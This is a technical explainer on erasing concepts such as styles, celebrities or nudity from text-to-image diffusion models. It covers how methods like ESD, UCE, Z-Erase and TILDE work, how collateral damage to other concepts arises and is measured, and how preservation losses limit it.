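# Preserving Other Concepts When a Concept Is Erased from an Image Generator

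## How concept erasure works and how its side effects are measured

Concept erasure changes a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written prompts, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a cartoon character, a painter's style, a real person's face, or nudity. These models learned from pictures collected across the web, including copyrighted and private ones, and an owner who receives a complaint can rarely afford to retrain the model from scratch. Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of ways to edit the trained model instead.

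The target concept is the one to be removed. Every other concept is a non-target concept, which the model should go on drawing as before. In practice it often fails to, and this unwanted change is called collateral damage. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) applied six well-known erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model used in much of this research. They then used an image classifier to detect non-target objects in the generated images. The unedited model drew these objects recognisably in about 92% of images, compared with 53% to 67% after erasure, depending on the method.

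### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its training takes real pictures and adds random noise to them in small steps, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to estimate, from the noisy version, which noise went in. In the notation of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, the training minimises

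$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid p)\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy picture at step $t$, $p$ the prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. (The picture is in fact a compressed version, a latent, which a decoder later expands to full size.) To draw something new, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this some 20 or 30 times. A random seed fixes the starting noise. The same seed, prompt, settings and weights give the same picture again, so a researcher can draw one picture before an edit and its twin after it.

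The prompt enters through a text encoder, usually the one from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, its embedding. These embeddings reach the picture through layers called cross-attention. A survey by Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, gives the standard formula:

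$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad Q=fW_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V.$$

Here $f$ holds the features of the half-finished picture, with one row for each position, $c$ holds the token embeddings, with one row for each token, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax turns the match between a position's query and each token's key into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the tokens' values in those proportions. The keys therefore determine where in the picture a token acts, and the values determine what it contributes there. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply only text embeddings, so they are often edited to change the influence of words without changing the weights that process the picture.

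### Three places to intervene

Fine-tuning methods erase a concept by training the network further. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), published in 2023 and still a common baseline, keeps a frozen copy of the original network beside the copy in training. The frozen network supplies two noise predictions, one for the target prompt $c$ and one for an empty prompt $\emptyset$, and the difference between them points towards the target. For the target prompt, the copy in training learns to output the empty-prompt prediction pushed away from the target with strength $\eta$, which is $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\emptyset)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(\emptyset)]$. Other methods instead steer the target towards a harmless anchor concept, such as "dog" for "Snoopy". In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report that erasure took 11 minutes with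 ESD on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card and an hour and a half with AGE, a later method that searches for suitable anchors as it trains.

A closed-form edit computes new weights from a formula, without training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) uses a least-squares formula to find a new $W_K$ or $W_V$ that sends the target's embedding to where the old matrix sent the anchor's, while keeping the shift in a list of retained concepts small. Zhang and colleagues timed it at about seven seconds on the same card. The approach also scales to long lists of targets. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports removing 100 celebrities in five seconds with a method of this family.

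Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and instead intervene while it generates each image. One of them, AdaVD, records the value vectors that the target concept produces. At each cross-attention layer, it then subtracts from the prompt's value vectors the component that lies along the recorded ones, and a gate keeps the subtraction small where the two are dissimilar. AdaVD needs no training, but it takes longer to generate each image. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reproduces timings from AdaVD's own evaluation of 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.9 for fine-tuned models. Li and colleagues regard such methods as fragile in open-source settings, presumably because anyone who has the model files can remove the extra step.

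### Why the damage spreads

All prompts run through the same weights. Take the simplest edit of a value matrix, writing embeddings as columns: to shift the output for a target embedding $c$ of length one by a vector $b$, add the matrix $bc^{\top}$. For any other embedding $p$ the output then shifts by

$$bc^{\top}p=(c\cdot p)\,b.$$

If $p$ also has length one and its overlap $c\cdot p$ with the target is 0.6, its output moves 60% as far as the target's, in the same direction. Only embeddings at right angles to $c$ keep the same output, and those of related concepts seldom are. Adding retained concepts to the least-squares formula reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a retained concept must still shift by at least $\lambda$ times the target's shift, where $\lambda$ measures how much the two overlap after a rescaling that depends on the concepts in the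 formula. Fine-tuning has no such simple formula, but it also changes weights that the model uses to draw everything else.

Upman and colleagues attribute the overlap between concepts to shared visual structure: shapes and textures common to cartoon characters, brushstrokes common to painters, and a generic face common to all celebrities. Kim and colleagues add things that merely appear together in training pictures, such as nudity and people, Van Gogh and stars, or the tench (a fish) and fresh water. The overlap may therefore not match any category a user would think of.

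Saha and colleagues measured each non-target prompt's distance from the target by the similarity between their CLIP embeddings and by the number of attributes (size, colour, material) that differed. Accuracy fell most for the prompts closest to the target on both measures, which is consistent with the geometry. In one example, erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair, whichever erasure method was used.

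### What it means to preserve a concept

Zhang and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let $p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c)$ be the distribution of pictures that the original model draws for prompt $c$, and $p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)$ the distribution after the edit. Preservation then means

$$D\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c)\big)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every prompt } c \text{ in the set to preserve},$$

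with $D$ some measure of difference and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. Erasure is a separate condition: for target prompts, the probability of an undesired picture must stay below some $\delta$.

The definition leaves open which prompts belong in the set. Saha and colleagues include everything except the target and its sub-concepts, so erasing "car" should remove "red car" but leave "bus". Kim and colleagues separate the concepts associated with the target into those to erase and those to keep, so erasing nudity should remove "naked" but leave "person". In practice, most methods protect an explicit retain set, which is a list of concepts, prompts or images. The effect on concepts outside that list has to be tested experimentally.

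It also leaves open what counts as a difference, and here three demands often get mixed up.

- *The same image.* With the same seed and prompt, the edited model draws the picture that the original would have drawn, down to the details. Li and colleagues apply this standard when they compare Mickey Mouse's hat and the number of his buttons before and after Snoopy's removal.
- *The same recognisable content.* The prompt "Mickey Mouse" still yields Mickey Mouse, perhaps in another pose and with a button missing.
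- *The same general quality.* Across ordinary prompts the pictures remain sharp, plausible and true to the text. A model can meet this demand after losing Mickey altogether, if few of the prompts mention him.

The formal definition is stricter than requiring the same content but looser than requiring the same image from each seed. It compares whole distributions of images, so a model that produced the same images from different seeds would fully satisfy it.

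Erasure can damage the rest of a picture when the prompt names the target alongside other things, as well as when the prompt doesn't mention the target. Saha and colleagues tested this with prompts of the form "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", after erasing "bench". The bench disappeared and the bird turned to wood. Over their whole set, by the CLIP classifier's count, the other object had the wrong attribute in 35% of images from the unedited model and in 52% to 61% after erasure. A retain set of prompts without the target doesn't directly protect against this. Both kinds of damage can occur in the same model. After the removal of nudity, several of the models that Kim and colleagues tested failed to draw a person for either "A nude person" or "A person".

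### The measures and what each one tests

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) tests whether the edited model still produces the same image as the original. It passes both pictures through a pretrained vision network and sums the differences between the network's internal features at each position. Identical pictures score zero. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports LPIPS together with CLIP-i, which uses CLIP to measure the similarity between the two models' pictures. CLIP-i is less strict than LPIPS because CLIP's summary of a picture preserves its content better than its exact layout.

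FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of pictures. A pretrained network, Inception-v3, turns every picture into a feature vector; each set then has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID means that two sets of pictures are more alike. FID is a useful test of preservation only when the edited model's pictures are compared with the original model's pictures for the same prompts, as in *TILDE* (2026). It then measures whether the pictures as a group have changed in content or look. Even two independent batches of a few hundred pictures from the same model have an FID above zero, because their means and covariances are only estimates. An FID of 2 or 3 on so few pictures therefore suggests that most of them hardly changed.

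Other papers, such as *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026), compute FID against real photographs. FID then measures general quality and does not directly measure preservation. An edited model can even score better than the original. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, unedited Stable Diffusion scores 14.12 on 30,000 captions. MACE, a method for erasing many concepts at once, scores a better 12.60 after removing Van Gogh, but its success at drawing stars falls from 0.89 to 0.05.

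That last figure is the CARE score, which Kim and colleagues devised for content that tends to accompany the target. (Upman and colleagues use the same acronym for an unrelated erasure method.) The edited model draws pictures from prompts that name the companion, here stars, and the score is the share of pictures for which CLIP ranks "stars" above 80 unrelated object names. It tests for recognisable content, and its correlation with human counts was 0.905. However, the score depends on the encoder. When SigLIP replaces CLIP, ESD's score for nudity removal drops from 0.89 to 0.23, while that of STEREO, a method trained to resist attacks, rises from 0.11 to 0.28 and overtakes it. Kim and colleagues describe the ranking as stable across the two encoders, which is hard to reconcile with this reversal.

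The CLIP score (CS) is the similarity between a picture and a text, usually multiplied by 100. On non-target prompts, a high score means that the picture still matches the prompt. When the text is the target's name, a lower score means stronger erasure. Pictures of Snoopy score 28.51 in the unedited model, 23.50 after the edit by Li and colleagues and 18.38 after RECE, another closed-form method. Li and colleagues argue that once Snoopy is gone, a still lower score usually indicates over-erasure. *TILDE* treats a high score as better on target prompts too, because it uses the score there to measure whether the picture matches the rest of the prompt. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested the CLIP score on pictures with and without target content and found it insufficient to tell whether the target was still there. It also found CLIP accuracy, which checks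 whether a picture is closer to the target's name or to an alternative, unreliable.

Erased and retained accuracy use a classifier to test whether content is recognisable. Erased accuracy is the share of pictures for target prompts in which the classifier still detects the target, and retained accuracy is the same share for non-target concepts. Faces are checked with a celebrity detector and objects with an ImageNet network, though papers increasingly use a vision-language model prompted with a question such as "Is there a car in the image?" The names of these measures also vary and are sometimes misleading. The "erasure success rate" in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) is the share of pictures that still show the target, so lower is better, whereas the "forgetting success rate" in *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) is the share that no longer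 show it. Some papers, including *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025), report retained accuracy separately for neighbours of the target (Impressionism after Van Gogh is erased) and for unrelated concepts. The accuracy for neighbours is more informative because erasure does the most damage to concepts close to the target.

Researchers test the edited model's general quality with captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. They use the captions as prompts, 1,000 in some papers and 30,000 in others, then compute CLIP score and FID. A bad score suggests widespread damage. Few of the captions involve concepts close to Snoopy or Monet, so a good score is only weak evidence that the edit preserved concepts similar to the erased one.

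### Why preservation figures need the erasure figure beside them

A method that does nothing leaves every picture unchanged, so LPIPS and FID against the original are zero and retained accuracy does not fall. No real method can be expected to beat it on preservation alone. Li and colleagues illustrate this numerically in an experiment that erases ten celebrities and aims to keep another hundred, with UCE as the comparison.

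| Measure | Unedited model | After UCE |
|---|---|---|
| FID on MS-COCO captions, against the original (lower is better) | 0 by definition | 83.81 |
| CLIP score on MS-COCO captions (higher is better) | 26.53 | 24.07 |
| Retained accuracy (higher is better) | 89.66% | 71.19% |
| Erased accuracy (lower is better) | 91.99% | 0.20% |
| Harmonic mean $H_o$ (higher is better) | 14.70 | 83.10 |

The last row combines the two accuracies:

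$$H_o=\frac{2}{(1-\mathrm{Acc}_e)^{-1}+(\mathrm{Acc}_r)^{-1}}.$$

$H_o$ is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the smaller of its two parts. The unedited model has excellent retained accuracy, but it scores only 14.70 because it fails to draw a recognisable target in just 8% of cases. A model too damaged to draw any recognisable face would score zero. $H_o$ does not show which part is low, so the two accuracies should be reported alongside it.

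Published comparisons include some methods that barely erase the target concept. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on erasing tench, a type of fish, the fine-tuning method Forget-Me-Not matched the unedited model's CARE score of 0.95 and had a slightly better FID. But the fish still appeared in 92.6% of the pictures, compared with 96.8% before erasure.

FID values also depend on the prompts, the number of pictures and the sampler settings, so a difference in FID between two methods is meaningful only when both numbers come from the same experimental set-up. Li and colleagues and Upman and colleagues both report FIDs for Concept Ablation, a fine-tuning method, after it has erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both use the same sampler and guidance strength, but Li and colleagues take 20 sampling steps and Upman and colleagues take 30. Their FIDs are close for Picasso (77.01 and 71.71)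 but far apart for Monet (63.80 and 138.72), so no constant factor converts one set into the other.

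## Preservation losses in fine-tuning

A fine-tuning method can limit collateral damage by training the network on two goals at once: losing the target concept and changing as little as possible on a retain set. *SELECT* (2025) gives this general objective, here in slightly different symbols:

$$\min_\theta\; D\big(f_\theta(c_t),\,f_{\theta_0}(a)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f_\theta(C_r),\,f_{\theta_0}(C_r)\big).$$

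Here $f_{\theta_0}$ is the behaviour of the original model, $f_\theta$ is that of the edited model, $c_t$ is the target, $a$ is the anchor, $C_r$ is the set of other concepts and $D$ is a measure of difference. The first term is the erasure loss, and the second is the preservation loss multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. The formula penalizes changes to the retained concepts but does not forbid them. In practice, $C_r$ is the retain set.

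One training step, in a common version, runs as follows.

1. The program draws a target prompt and a retained prompt, and for each a half-noised picture at a random stage of the denoising.
2. A frozen copy of the original network predicts the noise in both pictures. For the retained prompt, its prediction is the goal. For the target prompt, the goal is its prediction under the anchor, or the shifted prediction that ESD uses.
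3. The copy in training makes its own predictions, and the squared distances to the two goals are the two losses.
4. The optimiser computes the gradient of the weighted sum and moves the trainable weights a small distance against it.

A run typically takes about a thousand such steps. Methods differ mostly in what they use as the goal for the retained prompt.

### Replaying the original model's pictures

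The first widely copied preservation loss came from a method for adding a concept. DreamBooth (2022) teaches a model a new subject, such as one particular dog, from a handful of photographs. After training on those alone, the model tends to draw every dog as that dog. DreamBooth therefore generates a stock of pictures for the plain prompt "a dog" before training starts, and mixes them into the training data with the usual noise-prediction loss:

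$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid p_{\text{subject}})\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}\mid p_{\text{class}})\|^2 .$$

The second term is the prior-preservation loss. It needs no real photographs of other dogs, because the original model supplies them.

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced Concept Ablation, which uses the same technique for removal. To erase "Grumpy Cat", its noise-based variant generates pictures of ordinary cats (the anchor concept), labels them "Grumpy Cat" and trains on these pairs. It also trains on the same pictures with their correct label, "cat". This second loss is needed because the target's name often contains the anchor's, so changing the response to "Grumpy Cat" also changes the response to "cat". The retain set contains only the anchor, so the loss does not directly protect other named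 cats.

Some later methods replay only part of each picture. In *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the ordinary diffusion loss only outside the region that shows the target concept.

### Matching the original model's predictions

Replay teaches the network to recover the random noise that the program added. The alternative is to compare its prediction directly with the frozen network's:

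$$\mathcal{L}_{pr}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t\mid c_r)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t\mid c_r)\|^2 .$$

The two losses have nearly the same optimum. Many combinations of picture and noise could have produced a given noisy picture $z_t$. If $\bar\epsilon$ is the average noise over those combinations, the replay loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\bar\epsilon\|^2+\|\bar\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2 .$$

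The first part does not depend on the weights and only adds noise to the gradient. If the original network denoises its own pictures well, $\bar\epsilon$ is close to $\epsilon_{\theta_0}$ and the second part is the matching loss. Matching should therefore reach about the same solution with less gradient noise.

A comparison in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* fits this reasoning, although it concerns the erasure loss. The model-based variant of Concept Ablation trains the response to "Grumpy Cat" towards the network's own prediction for "cat". It converged faster than the noise-based variant and did less harm to surrounding concepts. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that the model-based variant also did better when they erased nudity from a much newer model. It left 333 detections of nudity, compared with 363 for the noise-based variant, and had a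 better FID (29.30 against 30.07).

AdvUnlearn (2024) trains ESD against adversarial prompts, which are worded to bring the target back. This makes the erasure harder to undo but damages ordinary pictures more. To limit that damage, AdvUnlearn adds a prediction-matching loss on simple prompts that name everyday objects. A language model first filters out objects related to the target so that the two losses don't contradict each other, but this leaves the target's close neighbours without explicit protection. According to Tu and colleagues, the anchoring loss of SPM, an adapter method, likewise protects distant, unrelated concepts. Other methods keep the matching loss but change which concepts it protects, for example by searching during training for those that the edit is damaging most.

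### Penalising changes to important weights

Selective Amnesia (2023) adds a penalty on the weights themselves, an idea from continual learning, where a network must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}(\text{target prompt, substitute pictures})+\lambda\sum_i\frac{F_i}{2}(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2+\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}(\text{retained prompts, replayed pictures}).$$

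The first part teaches the network to answer the target prompt with something else. The last is generative replay, as in DreamBooth. In the middle term, $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_{\theta_0}(x\mid c)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{2}\right],$$

averaged over pictures $x$ that the original model draws. A large $F_i$ means that a small change in that weight greatly alters how probable the model makes its own pictures. For a small change $\delta$ in all the weights, the divergence between the old and new distributions is roughly $\tfrac12\sum_i F_i\delta_i^2$, if one ignores interactions between weights. The penalty is thus an estimate of the damage, computed without drawing a single new picture. (Diffusion models do not give $\log p$ directly, so Selective Amnesia substitutes the training loss.)

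The estimate is accurate only near the original weights, but erasing a concept requires moving away from them. The estimate also cannot separate the target from its neighbours when both depend on the same weights. For example, a weight that shapes both Snoopy and other cartoon dogs has a high $F_i$, so the penalty discourages changes that would erase Snoopy as much as changes that would degrade the other dogs.

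### Training fewer weights

Freezing part of the network is an implicit form of preservation. ESD has two main variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and is intended for concepts that the prompt names, such as a painter. ESD-u trains only the other layers and is intended for content such as nudity, which can appear without being named. One would expect ESD-x to damage other concepts less, since it changes only how the prompt text enters the network.

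The tests in *TILDE* on Stable Diffusion 1.5 don't support this. A vision-language model judged whether each picture showed the concept. With characters and celebrities as targets, both variants removed nearly everything (98% for ESD-x, 97% for ESD-u). But ESD-x kept 23% of related concepts and 55% of unrelated ones recognisable, while ESD-u kept 36% and 77%. With objects, the two were about equal. With styles, ESD-x again preserved less (71% of related concepts against 81%), though it also erased more.

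SalUn, another 2023 method, trains only the individual weights with the largest gradients for the target. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, erased three painters' styles in turn. Retained accuracy on the other styles was 87% to 94% with SalUn, compared with 72% to 81% with ESD and 98% for the unedited model. But SalUn erased the target styles much less reliably. A classifier no longer recognised the style in 89% of pictures for Picasso, 74% for Monet and only 26% for Van Gogh, compared with 100% for all three with ESD. Much of SalUn's apparent advantage in preservation may come from changing the model less.

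### Results with and without the loss

The clearest way to test a preservation loss is to train the same method with and without it. Jiang and colleagues did this when removing nudity from Z-Image Turbo, an openly released model with six billion weights. Their method has two erasure losses, one on the network's predictions and one on the attention that the target's words receive. They counted nudity detections over 4,703 risky prompts and measured general quality on 10,000 MS-COCO captions.

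| Losses used in training | Nudity detections (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 649 | 26.33 | 31.47 |
| Prediction | 206 | 29.65 | 29.86 |
| Prediction and preservation | 235 | 26.42 | 31.28 |
| Prediction and attention | 148 | 30.04 | 29.12 |
| Prediction, attention and preservation | 161 | 26.46 | 31.25 |

In both comparisons, the preservation loss reverses more than 95% of the rise in FID. It also adds 29 detections (14%) without the attention loss and 13 (9%) with it. The improvement in general quality justifies this increase, but scores on MS-COCO captions don't measure how well the nearest concepts are preserved.

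*TILDE* reports a smaller test of those neighbours. When the model was trained only to remove Pikachu, related characters such as Squirtle and Charmander remained recognisable in 76% of pictures. Adding general retained prompts to the training raised this to 82%, and adding prompts about related concepts raised it to 84%. Erasure stayed at 98% or 99%, and accuracy on unrelated concepts stayed at 88%. Each figure comes from a few hundred pictures, so the gap between 82% and 84% is too small to show that related prompts work better. It is also unclear how far the gain extends beyond the concepts used in training. The test prompts were new, but a language model proposed the related concepts for both training and testing, so the two sets may overlap.

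### Why a fixed weight fails

Write $g_e$ for the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_p$ for that of the preservation loss. A step of size $\alpha$ against the weighted sum changes the preservation loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{pr}\approx-\alpha\,\big(g_e\cdot g_p+\lambda\|g_p\|^2\big).$$

If the erasure gradient $g_e$ and the preservation gradient $g_p$ have a positive dot product, a small step reduces both losses for any nonnegative weight $\lambda$ on the preservation loss. If the dot product is negative, a step that follows only the erasure gradient raises the preservation loss. To prevent this, $\lambda$ must be at least $-\,g_e\cdot g_p/\|g_p\|^2$, which changes from step to step.

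Suppose the model has just two weights and the erasure gradient is $g_e=(2,-1)$. The smallest sufficient $\lambda$ is 1 when $g_p=(0,1)$, but 5 when $g_p=(0,0.2)$. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 lets damage accumulate in the second case, while fixing it at 5 gives a combined gradient of $(2,4)$ in the first, so most of the step goes into restoring the retained concepts.

At the start of training, the copy being trained is identical to the original, so a matching loss and its gradient are both zero. The preservation loss therefore has no effect on the first step, however large its weight. It begins to act only after training has damaged the concepts it is meant to preserve.

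Jiang and colleagues report that fixed weights tend either to leave visible artefacts or to fail to remove the concept. They attribute this to conflict between gradients, which they consider especially severe in the newest type of image model.

### Z-Erase: a limit in place of a weight

That type is the single-stream diffusion transformer, of which Z-Image Turbo and HunyuanImage-3.0 are the two public examples that Jiang and colleagues tested. In place of cross-attention, a single-stream model joins text tokens and picture tokens into one sequence and passes them all through the same query, key and value matrices. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned these shared matrices in the usual way, the model produced noise. Z-Erase therefore adds a low-rank adapter, a small trainable correction $\Delta W$, that acts on text tokens only:

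$$H'=HW+S_T\,H\,\Delta W,$$

where $H$ holds all the tokens and $S_T$ is a matrix that sets the rows for picture tokens to zero. The picture tokens still pass through the original weights. This restriction alone prevents the collapse, and Jiang and colleagues gave it to all the fine-tuning methods that they compared with their own.

These models predict a velocity, the direction in which the half-finished picture should move, instead of the noise. The preservation loss is a matching loss that compares the edited and original models' velocities for retained prompts and for the empty prompt.

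Z-Erase then replaces the fixed weight with a limit on damage. At each step it looks for the direction $d$ that reduces the erasure loss most, subject to a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_d\; g_e\cdot d-\tfrac12\|d\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_p\cdot d\ge-\varepsilon .$$

Since the weights move by $-\alpha d$, the constraint means that the preservation loss may rise by at most about $\alpha\varepsilon$ per step. The solution is

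$$d^*=g_e+\lambda^*g_p,\qquad \lambda^*=\max\left(0,\;\frac{-\,g_e\cdot g_p-\varepsilon}{\|g_p\|^2}\right).$$

If the erasure gradient stays within the tolerance, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the step follows the erasure gradient alone. Otherwise, the formula adds just enough of the preservation gradient to bring the step back to the limit. In the two-weight example with $g_p=(0,1)$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\lambda^*$ is 0.9 and the step direction is $(2,-0.1)$.

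Computing $\lambda^*$ exactly would require a separate backward pass for each loss, which doubles the cost of training. Z-Erase instead adjusts $\lambda$ according to what the last step did to the preservation loss:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t-\beta\left[\frac{\mathcal{L}_{pr}(\theta_{t-1})-\mathcal{L}_{pr}(\theta_t)}{\alpha}+\varepsilon\right].$$

If the preservation loss rose by more than $\alpha\varepsilon$, the bracket is negative and $\lambda$ increases. Otherwise $\lambda$ decreases, which constrains erasure less. Jiang and colleagues use $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, so a rise of 0.0001 in the preservation loss raises $\lambda$ by about 0.01.

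Adding up the permitted rises gives a bound on the total damage after $t$ steps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pr}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{L}_{pr}(\theta_0)\lesssim O(t\,\varepsilon\,\alpha).$$

With 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the product $t\alpha$ is 1, so the permitted total is on the order of $\varepsilon$ itself. The guarantee is looser than this suggests. The proof drops a term proportional to $\alpha^2$ as negligible, but at the settings used for nudity $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are equal, so the dropped term can be as large as the one that remains. The proof also assumes plain gradient steps that satisfy the constraint exactly. The experiments instead use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight, and the approximate rule for $\lambda$. That rule divides a difference between two losses by 0.001, which magnifies any sampling noise in them a thousandfold. The bound is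 best read as an explanation of what $\varepsilon$ controls, and it covers only the prompts in the preservation loss.

Engineers still have to choose the tolerance by hand, and the choice depends on the kind of target. Jiang and colleagues set it to 0.001 for nudity, violence and artistic styles, and to 0.01 for objects, abstract concepts and celebrities, which they found harder to separate from other concepts or less sensitive to a looser limit. A smaller value preserved more and erased less. Engineers may find a limit on damage easier to interpret than a weight.

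The results are strongest for unsafe content. On Z-Image Turbo, Z-Erase cut nudity detections from 649 to 161, while FID rose from 26.33 to 26.46. UCE left slightly fewer detections (157), but its FID rose to 38.38. For violence, Z-Erase left 324 of 1,086 detections, the fewest of any method tested, with an FID of 27.62. On HunyuanImage-3.0, it cut nudity detections from 628 to 145 with little change in FID.

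Z-Erase does less well on ordinary objects, such as churches and cats. For each category, Jiang and colleagues report one CLIP-based score for the erased concepts and another for the retained ones. On Z-Image Turbo, the score for erased objects fell from 24.7 to 23.1 and the score for retained concepts fell from 32.1 to 28.9, so the retained concepts lost twice as much as the targets. A competing method that blanks out the target's text embedding in selected layers lowered the erased score to 17.5 with almost the same retained score, 28.7. The balance was much better for styles, where Z-Erase lowered the erased score by 7.5 points and the retained score by 0.7. The ablation removes whole losses, so it does not show how much of Z-Erase's advantage comes from the moving multiplier and how much a well-chosen fixed weight would have achieved.

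### What the model should be held to

All these losses take the original model's output as correct. Another standard is the output of a model trained from scratch without the target data, which researchers call a retain-only model. The two standards differ most for prompts close to the target. Suppose the original model draws "a swirling night sky over a village" much as Van Gogh would have. The fine-tuned model should keep those swirls under the first standard, but under the second it should draw the sky as a retain-only model would.

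Cho and colleagues built an approximation to the second standard. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a collection of pictures in 50 artistic styles, and trained retain-only models on the same collection without Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh. Their measure, FADE, compares how probable each of two models makes the other's pictures:

$$\mathrm{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ret}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{ret}}(x\mid c)}{p_{\theta}(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta}(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ret}}(x\mid c)}\right].$$

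The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. Between two retain-only models trained from different random seeds, it was 0.27 to 1.92. Between the unedited model and the retain-only models, it was 84 to 108. Erasure increased this distance in every case, to 176 to 209 with ESD and 328 to 342 with EDiff, another fine-tuning method. Both methods had removed the style almost perfectly, according to the classifier.

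FADE mainly measures how a model responds to target prompts, so these figures are not evidence of damage to other styles. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the retain-only models produced images in a consistent but wrong style, while ESD and EDiff produced images with no particular style. Cho and colleagues object that this lack of style reveals what was removed, though that may not matter to an owner who only has to stop the model from imitating a painter.

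The two standards are similar for non-target concepts. The retain-only models had a retained accuracy of 93%, compared with 98% for the model trained on every style. Missing data alone could therefore explain a loss of about five points, but ESD lost 17 to 26 points. The original model is also already available, whereas a retain-only model requires the retraining that erasure is meant to avoid. So the original model is the more practical reference for preservation, except for concepts very close to the target.

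*TILDE* names the retain-only model as the ideal but does not train towards it. Its actual goal is the smallest change from the original model that suppresses the target. If $E(x)\ge0$ measures how strongly a picture shows the target, the goal is the distribution closest to the original, by average Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which the expected value of $E$ stays below a limit. The solution is

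$$p^*(x\mid c)=\frac{p_{\theta_0}(x\mid c)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z(c)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a prompt yields Pikachu in half the pictures, a cat in 30% and a dog in 20%. With Pikachu suppressed, the goal is 60% cats and 40% dogs. No one has to choose an anchor, and the harmless results keep their proportions.

In practice, $E$ is computed from the CLIP similarity between the picture and the target's name, and is set to zero below a threshold. Much of the preservation depends on this threshold. Without it, Pikachu was still completely removed, but recognition of related characters fell from 76% to 8% and of unrelated concepts from 88% to 49%, because every picture has some similarity to Pikachu and was therefore penalized.

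Training uses a GFlowNet method, which teaches the model to produce each result with a probability proportional to its score instead of seeking only the highest-scoring results. Simply maximising the reward for avoiding Pikachu reduced accuracy on unrelated concepts to 33%. The basic version trains only on prompts for the target concept. Its goal is defined for every prompt, but training doesn't check the results for other prompts, which can still change because they share the same adapter weights. Training takes three to five hours per concept on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card.

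| Method and targets | Target removed | Related concepts kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation, objects | 61% | 91% | 90% |
| TILDE, objects | 97% | 72% | 86% |
| Concept Ablation, characters | 97% | 59% | 87% |
| TILDE, characters | 99% | 64% | 87% |
| Concept Ablation, styles | 86% | 72% | 87% |
| TILDE, styles | 88% | 76% | 84% |

TILDE and Concept Ablation erase characters and styles about equally well, but TILDE preserves related concepts four or five points better and does so without an anchor. For objects, TILDE erases far more but preserves less, so the comparison does not show which method has the better trade-off.

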